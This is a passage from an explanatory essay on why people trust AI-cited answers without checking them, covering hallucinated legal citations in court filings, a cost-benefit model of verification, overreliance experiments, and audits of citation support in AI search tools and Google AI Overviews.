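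When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the attorneys stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, so the attorneys had in effect asked the assistant whether it was sure. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two attorneys and their firm, and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Automation bias may explain why the attorneys trusted the cases at first, but it doesn't excuse their conduct after the doubts arose, which Castel found to be in bad faith.

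Many others have since made the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database of such cases in April 2025 to find out whether AI errors in court were a real problem. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

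Most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. But more than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), which is at least a third of the total. This fits the older finding that expertise doesn't protect people from automation bias, although some of these lawyers may have been careless or overworked long before they used AI.

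The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to the date of her article. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. It follows a steep rise, since the first three quarters of 2026 account for more than half of the cases in the database.

Consultants have had similar trouble. In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a publication on AI by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG was full of hallucinations, meaning material made up by an AI system. The article also included a warning from GPTZero that citation hallucinations are rising. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has an interest in the problem.

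### Invented cases and misread ones

The simplest of the four tests of a citation is whether the source exists. An invented case fails it, while a real case that doesn't say what the lawyer claims passes it but fails the test of support. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. For *Mata*, Charlotin's database lists ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law.

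Different checks catch these errors. Hicks works at the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records and offers a free tool for looking up citations. Software developers can use a version that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million on file and flags the ones it can't find. As Hicks acknowledges, it can't check whether a case supports the point a lawyer cites it for, and that still takes careful reading. A lawyer may also make the subtler mistake of citing a real case and describing it accurately without noticing that a higher court has since overturned it.

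Invented cases are much easier to catch than real cases that don't support the claim, so they probably make up a larger share of the errors that courts notice than of the errors that lawyers file. An opposing lawyer who can't find a case in any database has an obvious reason to complain, but one who finds it under the right name and in the right court may not read the whole opinion to see whether it supports the claim.

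Technology may also be fixing invented references faster than other errors. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, covered by *Nature*, in which researchers gave 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 the prompts that had exposed 50 known quirks in earlier models. The newer models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist. The analysis had not gone through peer review. But scientific papers have contained more invented references since 2023, according to Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University. He thinks the likely reason is that more people now use language models, including old ones.

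Retrieval should help too, because it gives the system real cases to cite, but tools built on it still hallucinate. *Hallucination Free?* (2025), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested leading AI legal research tools, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the study for hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The tools may have improved since the test. But lawyers pay for them partly because they expect them to be more reliable than a general chatbot, so they may check them less. AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal research providers, also appear among the court incidents up to December 2025 in Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026).

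At least one set of court rules, quoted by UNC Law Library, now requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Software can do most of the work of confirming that a case exists, but somebody has to open the case to check that it is cited accurately.

### Why the court cases give no rate

The 2,334 cases don't show how often lawyers and litigants fail to check, because no court counts all the documents filed with the help of AI. To take two invented totals, 2,334 bad documents would be about 2.3% of 100,000 filings but 0.02% of ten million. Social Science Space could therefore be right to call the growth during 2025 an "explosion", and Charlotin could also be right in telling Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered."

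The count of 2,334 cases is incomplete. Charlotin includes a case only when a court has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The database misses invented cases that nobody notices, or that a judge notices but doesn't mention. It also misses successful checks, such as when a lawyer opens every case cited in an AI-written draft and deletes two that don't exist.

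For the same reason, the recent fall in cases is hard to interpret. AI use has grown in at least part of the profession. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More use and fewer cases would normally mean fewer errors per filing, and better models may well be the reason. But judges may also have stopped remarking on every incident, and some errors may have shifted from invented cases to misread ones, which people are less likely to notice.

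Court filings are unusual because their readers have a strong motive to find mistakes. Opposing lawyers gain if they can show that a citation is false, and the judge has to decide the case on the authorities presented. A consultant's report may have no such reader, and the woman asking about magnesium has only herself to check the answer.

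## Why do people accept a cited answer without checking it?

Checking a source takes effort and usually just confirms the answer. The woman asking about magnesium would have to open the trial report, find the right passage and compare it with the sentence in the answer. Whether this is worth doing depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be. She can often estimate how serious it would be, but she has to guess the chance of error from clues such as a familiar outlet's name, confident writing or the assistant's past performance.

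### When is a check worth making?

A simple model of her choice has four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- **d** is the chance that a check would reveal the error, if there is one.
- **L** is the loss from adopting a wrong answer.
- **c** is the cost of checking.

Checking a cited answer prevents a loss (L) only if the answer is wrong (probability p) and the reader notices the error (probability d), so a check saves her p × d × L on average. She spends c on the check whether or not she finds an error, so checking is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c.

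Suppose checking a cited answer takes a reader three minutes and would reveal 70% of errors. We can measure the loss from accepting a wrong answer as the number of minutes she would give up to avoid it. If one answer in ten is wrong, checking is worthwhile when that loss exceeds 3 ÷ (0.10 × 0.7), or about 43 minutes. If one in fifty is wrong, the loss has to exceed about 214 minutes.

If the advice to take the tablets an hour before bed is wrong, she loses almost nothing, so it isn't worth checking. If the tablets aren't safe with a medicine she takes, the loss could be far more than 214 minutes, so she should check that claim whether the assistant gets one answer in ten wrong or one in fifty. The claim that magnesium helps people fall asleep is in between. If it is wrong, she wastes some money and a few weeks hoping the tablets will work, a loss she might value at two hours. Checking is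 then worthwhile at the higher error rate but not at the lower one.

People who don't check may be behaving rationally, and the model largely supports this view. Many searches are about things that hardly matter, so the very low click rate on AI Overview sources doesn't prove that people are making a mistake.

But the reader has to act on her own estimate of p, which may be wrong. If she believes that 2% of answers are wrong when the truth is 10%, she can reason correctly and still skip every worthwhile check where the loss is between 43 and 214 minutes. For the two-hour loss, she thinks a check would save her 1.7 minutes on average, when it would actually save her 8.4.

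A reader deciding whether to check a citation may also overlook losses that fall on other people. When a lawyer cites an invented case in a filing, it harms the client, the opposing side and the court. A check can be a poor use of the reader's own time and still be worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted.

### Effort and rewards in a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar model in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

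People who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in easy ones. Adding an explanation that drew the route made no clear difference in either, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium ones. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. The researchers think an explanation helps when it makes checking an answer much easier than solving the problem alone.

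The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which contained the same information but was tedious to follow. They adopted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn route, and about as many as people with no explanation. In another version, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group adopted a wrong answer, though the group had only 15 people.

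People also adopted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the final study, participants could give up part of their pay for an explanation, and they gave up more for a drawn route than for written directions.

These results fit the model well. The drawn route makes checking take less effort, and the larger bonus means a mistake loses people more money. But the written directions may also have made errors harder to find. Some people may have followed them, lost their place and missed the wall. Overreliance rates include both those people and the ones who never tried to check, so the results don't prove that people made a strategic choice each time.

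A link to a long trial report is more like the written directions than the drawn route, because the reader has to find the evidence and match it to the claim. Citations are also harder to use than any explanation in the maze studies. Each maze had one right exit, the explanation always contained the evidence of a mistake, and participants had practised with feedback. A cited page may contain nothing that would expose the error, and the woman asking about magnesium may never learn whether the answer was right.

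### Do people check more when more is at stake?

In Ryser and colleagues' survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany or Switzerland, 11% of those who used AI models described adjusting their trust to the situation. One trusted the information "100%" if it was fine to be wrong, but only "70-80%" if it had to be correct. An answer doesn't become less accurate when more depends on it, so the person probably meant that they would rely on it without checking in the first case but not in the second, which is what they should do according to the model.

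Curiosity may matter more than the stakes. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) studied 40 people who read news articles that gave different amounts of information about AI's role in writing them. Interviews suggested that interest in the topic was the main reason for checking sources, followed by trust. The model doesn't include curiosity, but we can think of it as making checking less of a burden, since someone interested in a subject may enjoy reading the source. Readers may then check the answers they find interesting and skip dull ones that could harm them, such as a list of drug interactions.

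### A familiar name instead of a check

Reading a source's name takes much less time than reading the source. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes Northwestern University researchers' interviews with 20 people about using AI for news. Participants said they scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking. According to Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, some called this a "transitive property", meaning that because they trust CNN, they can trust an AI answer that cites it.

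This reasoning overlooks the possibility that the assistant may have misreported CNN's article. Suppose the articles are right 98% of the time and the assistant reports them correctly 92% of the time. Both are then true only about 90% of the time, so a reader who relies on CNN's reputation alone would expect 2% of the answers to be wrong when about 10% are. This is the same mistake as in the example above. The figures are invented, but any errors the assistant adds will make the answer less reliable than the outlet it cites.

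Glancing at a source's name is a quick and sensible way to check whether the source is suitable, but not whether it supports the sentence. Even the name may be unreliable. In the Tow Center's tests, chatbots misattributed quotes, made up links and sometimes cited copies of articles instead of the originals.

The people in these interviews knew the answers were imperfect, but Hagar said they thought the convenience was worth it for most of what they were doing. All 20 preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, though they still relied on authoritative outlets for deeper research and important stories. With so few participants, the interviews can't show how common these habits are.

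### The reassurance of being able to check

People may also feel reassured by a citation because they could check it if they wanted to. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, points out that she can't always guard her stamp collection, so she often has to leave it with other people, presumably ones she trusts. Trusting them lets her stop watching the collection herself. Ding and colleagues apply this idea to citations, arguing that being able to check an answer makes it seem more trustworthy, whether or not the reader checks it.

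Accepting citations without checking them can be reasonable when the author is human. Critics can check the sources a writer names, so the writer has a reason to describe them accurately, and readers benefit from this even if they never look anything up. This reasoning is weaker for an AI answer written for one person. An article may have thousands of readers, any of whom could find a mistake and publicise it, but the woman who asked about magnesium may be the only person who ever sees the answer, so if she doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

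Nobody has properly tested this explanation, because none of the four experiments on citations and trust compared working links with otherwise identical links that don't open. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) offers an anecdote from a search tool for newspaper reporters investigating Jeffrey Epstein. The tool's developers write that the reporters were sceptical of its answers, but that citations gave them something concrete to "inspect and trust". Reporters have professional reasons to verify what they publish, so their trust may have come from inspecting the sources. Someone reading at home could feel the same trust without checking them.

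Some readers may even assume that the system has already checked the answer, though a citation doesn't show that it has. The evidence that readers assume this is weak, since it consists largely of remarks like one from a person Warren and colleagues interviewed, who took a link as a sign of research.

### Fluent writing

Good writing can make an answer seem more reliable than it is. Ryser and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were accurate. A clear explanation from a human writer is some evidence of knowledge, because someone who doesn't understand a medical trial will usually write about it vaguely or get tangled up. But a language model can write a clear, well-organised paragraph that misreports the trial.

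A confident tone is also an unreliable sign of accuracy. CJR reports that Tow Center research found AI answers may sound certain when they are wrong or tentative when they are right. A reader who checks only the answers that sound unsure will therefore miss some errors and spend time checking some answers that are correct.

### Why better systems get checked less

As an assistant improves, checking its answers becomes less worthwhile, so a rational reader will do less of it. Suppose the woman asks 1,000 questions and would lose 100 minutes each time she adopted a wrong answer. As before, a check takes three minutes and reveals 70% of errors.

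| | 10% of answers are wrong | 4% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from a check | 7 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| Does she check? | Yes | No |
| Wrong answers she receives | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong answers she catches | 70 | 0 |
| Wrong answers she adopts | 30 | 40 |
| Total time lost, including checks | 6,000 minutes | 4,000 minutes |

The better assistant makes less than half as many errors, but its user accepts more of them. She is still better off overall, because she saves 3,000 minutes of checking. But if the errors harm other people, the better assistant leaves those people worse off. A doctor who stops checking saves her own time, but her patients are harmed by ten more mistakes.

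This example assumes that she knows how often the assistant is wrong. In practice, she has to estimate this from experience, and she notices only some of the errors. If ten answers in a hundred are wrong but she notices only two of them, she may conclude that the error rate is 2%. She will then check less, notice even fewer errors and become more confident.

Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents seem to have been in this position. One put their trust at "90-95%" because they usually got very good answers. They may have, but they could only count the bad answers they had recognised. Others seem to have first learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey. One wrote that they now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given them.

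Noticing errors doesn't always reduce trust. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of respondents said it hadn't changed, while 31% reported a significant loss. Some of the 49% may already have expected a few mistakes and so had no reason to change their minds.

But a mistaken belief about the error rate can't explain everything. The students in the NASA experiment underestimated the aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong directives. Their joystick task may have made checking seem like a lot of effort. They may also have followed the directives out of habit, without weighing anything up, which the model doesn't cover.

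Telling people to be more sceptical may not correct excessive trust in AI. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tried this in two image-classification experiments in which the AI's advice got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, the German research group behind the study. A general warning makes people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones, without helping them tell the two apart.

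### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

A reader who doesn't want to check can instead admit that she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people rarely do this when an AI answer is available. The paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports five experiments with 3,132 people.

Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%.

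The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests in that experiment, so the researchers ran a replication with stored answers. People without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 3%. The researchers describe all the stored answers as incorrect, but one of them, that the turtle in *Momo* is green, is on their own list of acceptable answers. This error is too small to affect the main result.

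Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with access to it. Some people with access must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In the first of these experiments, people who could ask the AI still declined only 2% of the questions and got 17% right. Under these rules, they would have lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about seven cents for people without AI.

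The money did have some effect. In that experiment, people asked for advice on 4.9 of six questions, compared with 5.4 when nothing was at stake, and gave more correct answers. In the next one, the researchers reminded participants of the payments before every question, and people with access to AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as an AI Overview does. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this.

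Capraro told IBM that the behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The paper argues that it can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the tool was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found AI reliable on other subjects has some reason to expect it to know about films, and three leading models the researchers tried often got these questions right, except for a question about a character's car. If a participant thought the AI was probably right, adopting its answer was reasonable. The experiments show how badly people can do when their trust is misplaced, but they don't show how often that happens in everyday use.

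Other research suggests that people tend to use too little advice. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in which people gave too much weight to their own judgement and too little to an adviser's, especially when the adviser was very good. The two findings may be compatible. Someone who already has a view can keep it or move partway towards the adviser's, but someone who has no idea what colour a uniform was has no view to adjust and can't choose a midpoint between blue and yellow. The woman asking about magnesium is closer to the second case, since she asked because she didn't know.

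The experiments don't directly test citations, because the stored answers were plain text without any. They also can't show how often people checked the advice, since the researchers didn't record whether participants looked elsewhere. They do show that people will adopt an answer, and feel much more confident, without any source beside it. Adding links might have made the wrong answers even more convincing, but it might also have led a few people to evidence against them, such as a photograph of the team in red and white.

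## How often does the cited source fail to support the claim?

In two large audits from spring 2026, the cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews, and 31% of the citations given by ten AI models did not support the claims they were attached to. Other audits report failure rates above 50%, largely because they count different things.

### How a citation gets attached

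Either the model writes the citation markers itself or a separate program adds them afterwards. The separate program may run its own search, so it can cite pages the model never read, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* ("RAG" is short for retrieval-augmented generation).

A citation added after a sentence is written can't show where the sentence came from, while a marker the model writes itself may show this but isn't guaranteed to.

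Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also influenced what the model wrote. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may answer from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful. It may instead make an incorrect citation, such as a page about Berlin's nightlife, because the word "Berlin" appears there.

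Faithfulness, or whether the assistant took its answer from the cited page, matters more to readers who don't open the citation. Readers who open a correct citation will find the claim there either way. Suppose a health agency changed its advice on magnesium last month. An assistant that takes its answer from the agency's page will give the new advice. One that answers from its training data and then looks for a page with similar wording may repeat the old advice and cite the agency for it.

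Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a Cohere model designed for answering from documents, picks citations by matching words. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added only that phrase to the end of another passage, and asked the question again. In the cases where the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited the first time, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

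This result doesn't justify the abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is the share of altered passages that were cited, and ordinary documents don't have stray phrases added to the end. Some of the relevant passages may also have supported the statement. The 12% for random passages is easier to interpret, because a random passage usually contains nothing relevant except the planted phrase. It comes from a single model, but it shows that matching words can be enough to get a passage cited.

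### Precision and recall in one answer

Checking faithfulness requires access to the system, so most audits measure only whether the cited page supports the claim. To illustrate the two standard measures, suppose the woman asks for more information about magnesium tablets and gets an answer with four claims and five citations.

| Claim | Cited pages | Do they support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The tablets can cause diarrhoea. | A health agency's fact sheet and a hospital leaflet | Both do |
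| They can make some antibiotics less effective. | A pharmacy guide and a supplement company's blog | The guide does, but the blog doesn't mention antibiotics |
| They help older people fall asleep faster. | A trial report | No, the trial recorded only how rested people felt |
| People with kidney disease should ask a doctor first. | None | No citation, although the health agency's fact sheet says this |

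Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Three of the five citations do, so precision is 60%. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Only the claims about diarrhoea and antibiotics are fully supported, so recall is two out of four, or 50%.

An assistant can improve one of these scores without improving the other. If it dropped the blog and the trial report, its precision would rise to 100% and its recall would stay at 50%. The claim about sleep would be no better supported, but the reader would lose a link that could expose the problem. If the assistant instead attached all five pages to every claim, recall would rise to 75%, because the fact sheet mentions kidney disease. The woman would have twenty links to sort through, many of them useless.

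### The first audits

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) was the first large audit to use these measures. Human judges examined answers from four AI search engines. Average precision was 74.5% and average recall was 51.5%, so about a quarter of the citations didn't support their sentence, and nearly half of the sentences lacked full support.

The engines ranked differently on the two measures. Bing Chat's links were more likely to support the sentences they were attached to, with a precision of 89.5% compared with 72.0% for NeevaAI. But NeevaAI's sentences were more likely to have support among their links, with a recall of 67.6% compared with 58.7% for Bing Chat.

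In March 2025, the Tow Center published *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, an audit of eight AI search tools. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar gave each tool excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Most people don't use search tools this way, and a tool that can't identify an article from an excerpt might still summarise it accurately once it has the page. The audit is therefore better evidence of how often tools misidentify sources than of how often the sources they cite fail to support their claims.

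For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists from 22 public broadcasters to assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, which included missing citations as well as misleading ones, in 31% of the answers. They found at least one significant problem of any kind in 45%. Gemini raised the sourcing average, with such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other three assistants.

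### Ten models and three scores

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined far more citations and checked both whether each source supported the sentence and whether it was a sensible choice. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects such as medicine, law, cooking and programming. In March and April 2026, they put each one to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The models could search the web and had no instructions about how to cite.

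The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers downloaded as many of the cited pages as they could and had another model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, classify the citations. After they discarded unusable citations, 761,495 remained. Each received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

| Score | What it compares | Citations that failed |
|---|---|---|
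| Fidelity | The sentence and the text of the cited page | 30.6% |
| Suitability | The kind of source and its subject | 27.1% |
| Alignment | The purpose of the page and the kind of question | 5.1% |

The alignment score catches mismatches such as a sales page cited in answer to a factual question.

The suitability score comes from a table that the researchers drew up and 100 specialists checked. For a medical subject, a government agency or a research paper scores 5, a news article 3, a company's page 2, and a blog or forum 1. In programming, forums score 5, because developers often settle questions there. The trial report and the fact sheet in the first magnesium answer would pass, but the supplement company's blog would fail.

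The table rates types of source rather than individual pages, so a careful doctor's blog fails and a badly run trial passes. In medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of citations failed on suitability, compared with 21.1% in other subjects. Part of that gap arises because the table has stricter rules for forums and companies in most of these subjects.

The fidelity score has five levels: the page supports the claim, states it more cautiously, contradicts it, mentions only something loosely related, or doesn't contain it at all. Only the last two count as failures. Seo and colleagues say that 30.6% of citations "distort their sources", but that isn't quite what they measured, because citations to pages that contradict the claim count as passes, and in four-fifths of the failures (24.5% of all citations) the judge couldn't find the claim on the page.

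Fidelity failures ranged from 12.3% of citations for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini. A reader could easily miss such differences. For example, when the researchers asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of those citations failed on fidelity, whereas Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations failed.

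### Do faithful models choose worse sources?

*Verified Misguidance* found that models that do better on fidelity tend to do worse on suitability. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest fidelity failure rate, 12.3%, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable sources.

The pattern is similar for individual citations. The shares that Seo and colleagues publish imply that about 24% of citations to unsuitable sources failed on fidelity, compared with about 33% of citations to suitable ones. Perhaps a blog post that answers the question in plain words is easier to summarise than an official document.

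But the evidence for a real trade-off is thin. The ten models came from five companies, and models from the same company mostly behaved alike, so they amount to something closer to five cases than ten. Comparisons between models from the same company don't consistently show a trade-off either. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on both scores. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, failed on fidelity in 18.0% of its citations, compared with 34.1% for the company's standard model, and their suitability rates differed by less than two percentage points. Google's two models did show a small trade-off, with each ahead by about three points on one of the two scores.

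The measurement method may also have created some of the pattern. The researchers kept only the first 50,000 characters of each page, roughly 8,000 words. If a claim came from a later part of a long government report, the judge would have concluded that the report didn't contain it. Few blog posts are that long, so the cut-off would mostly lower the scores of models that cite official documents.

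A bigger worry is that the companies return citations in different forms, so Seo and colleagues extracted the text to be checked in different ways. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, which may include a sentence that the source was never meant to support. For Anthropic, they used a field called "cited_text", which Anthropic's developer documentation describes as an extract from the source, not from the answer. If they used the field as their paper describes, the judge was comparing each source with its own text, which could explain why the two Claude models scored so well. The paper attributes 88% of the variation in fidelity to differences between companies, but differences in how the text was extracted would produce the same result.

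### How solid is the 30.6%?

A single AI judge made all the classifications. Seo and colleagues compared its fidelity scores for 200 citations with the majority view of three people and found a respectable 90.5% agreement. The judge doesn't seem to have favoured its maker, OpenAI, whose two models had some of the worst fidelity scores. But if the people read the same extracts as the judge, the comparison couldn't show whether a page had been cut short or the wrong sentence extracted.

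Missing pages are harder to allow for. The researchers could download the pages for only 63.2% of citations, and about 60% remained after they discarded unusable pages. The overall fidelity failure rate would be about 18% if every citation they couldn't judge was sound and about 58% if every one was bad, though neither extreme is likely.

The paper calls its rates conservative lower bounds because forums, blogs and social media blocked the downloads most often. That argument is reasonable for suitability in medicine, where such sources score 1. But it doesn't work for fidelity, because the citations to unsuitable sources that the judge could examine failed less often than the rest. Counting contradictions as failures would raise the fidelity failure rate, so the true rate could be above or below 30.6%.

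Depending on the model, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations led to pages that had disappeared or couldn't be opened. One pointed to the Fifth National Climate Assessment on a US government site that had closed months earlier. It would have scored 5 for suitability, but a reader couldn't have used it to check the claim.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for whole answers. The abstract says that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, while the introduction says up to 90%. The detailed results range from 71.3% of answers for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for one of xAI's models, so 96% fits the data and 90% may be left over from an earlier draft. Both figures are shares of the worst model's answers, not of users. An answer counts even if its only fault is that one of its sources is a blog on an unsuitable subject.

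The share of answers with at least one failed citation depends heavily on how many citations an assistant gives. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed on fidelity, but it gave an average of 12.7 per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure. If failures were scattered at random, about 83% of its answers would contain one, so they seem to cluster in certain answers. An assistant that cited a single page per answer would look much better on this measure, even if it left most of its claims without a source.

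### One in nine claims in AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied a product that many people see without choosing to use AI. They ran 55,393 trending Google searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. A language model split the Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each one with the text of all the pages its Overview cited. By this measure, 11.0% of the claims lacked support. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reported this figure as "one in nine".

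For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the point. For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. One Overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although a source it cited said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the ticket-selling site AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. That claim may well be true, since a page that lists other sellers doesn't rule out AXS.

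The 11% may be too high, because the researchers didn't download pages from social media or YouTube. The rate would fall to 5.3% if every contradicted or unmentioned claim in an Overview that cited such a page were sound. This assumption is very generous, since a video that supports a claim doesn't cancel out an article that contradicts it. Live information also caused false alarms. Fewer than half of the claims in the climate category had support, mainly because weather pages had changed before the researchers downloaded them.

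The 11% figure may also be too low. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, but only 20 of the 100 were verdicts of clear support, the label given to 84.6% of all claims. A sample of 20 is too small to show whether the model missed failures in a few per cent of such claims. If 3% of the claims labelled as clearly supported had no support, the overall rate would rise to about 13.6%. The method is also lenient, because a claim passes if any page cited in the Overview supports it, even when the link beside the claim leads to a different page.

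Cited sources supported 94.8% of health claims, the highest share of any category, though this figure comes from only 74 Overviews. It is encouraging for the woman asking about magnesium, but trending health searches may be quite different from her question.

### Credible sources don't ensure support

Xu and colleagues also scored the cited websites for credibility, using ratings of news sites that run from 0 to 1. The sites in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all ordinary results on the first page. But people tend to click near the top of the page, and in a search-by-search comparison, the top ordinary result averaged 0.777 and the Overview's sources 0.740. Someone who would otherwise have opened only the top result therefore gets slightly less credible sources from the Overview.

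The ratings covered only about 60% of the links in Overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of AI Overviews on medical questions, cites earlier work in which Overviews relied more than ordinary search on content such as anonymous social media posts. But Xu and colleagues found that such content made up 14.2% of links in Overviews, compared with 49.9% on the first page of ordinary results. The searches and dates differed, and Google may have changed how it picks sources in the meantime.

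Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility was largely independent of whether it supported the claim. So even when readers rightly trust an outlet they recognise, the outlet's credibility is little evidence that the Overview has reported it correctly.

### More accurate answers with worse support

For The New York Times, an AI startup called Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI created. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* reports that 85% of the answers were accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to the newer Gemini 3 model. Landymore's *Analysis Finds That Google’s AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation at a Scale* reports that the share of answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56% over the same period. The two articles differ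 on whether those last two percentages are shares of all answers or only of the accurate ones.

Either way, the answers became more accurate while their citations became less useful. The distinction between correct and faithful citations suggests one explanation. A stronger model may answer more questions correctly from its training, then link to pages that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. Nobody has tested this in AI Overviews, and Google may have changed its search process along with the model.

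Google told the Times that the test had "serious holes", saying that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi also used AI to check the answers. These objections matter more for the individual percentages than for the change between them, because each round used the same number of searches from the same test.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

Oumi's 56% and the 11% that Xu and colleagues found in the same product a month or two later differ mostly because they are in different units. Oumi counted answers, while the 11% is a share of claims. Only 41.9% of the Overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit had support for every claim, so 58.1% had at least one unsupported claim. That is close to Oumi's 56%, though the match may be luck, since the questions were very different.

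The invented answer about magnesium shows how much the choice of unit matters. It has a different failure rate under each method.

| What the audit counts | Failure rate for the invented answer | Who counts this way |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that don't support their claim | 2 of 5, or 40% | Seo and colleagues |
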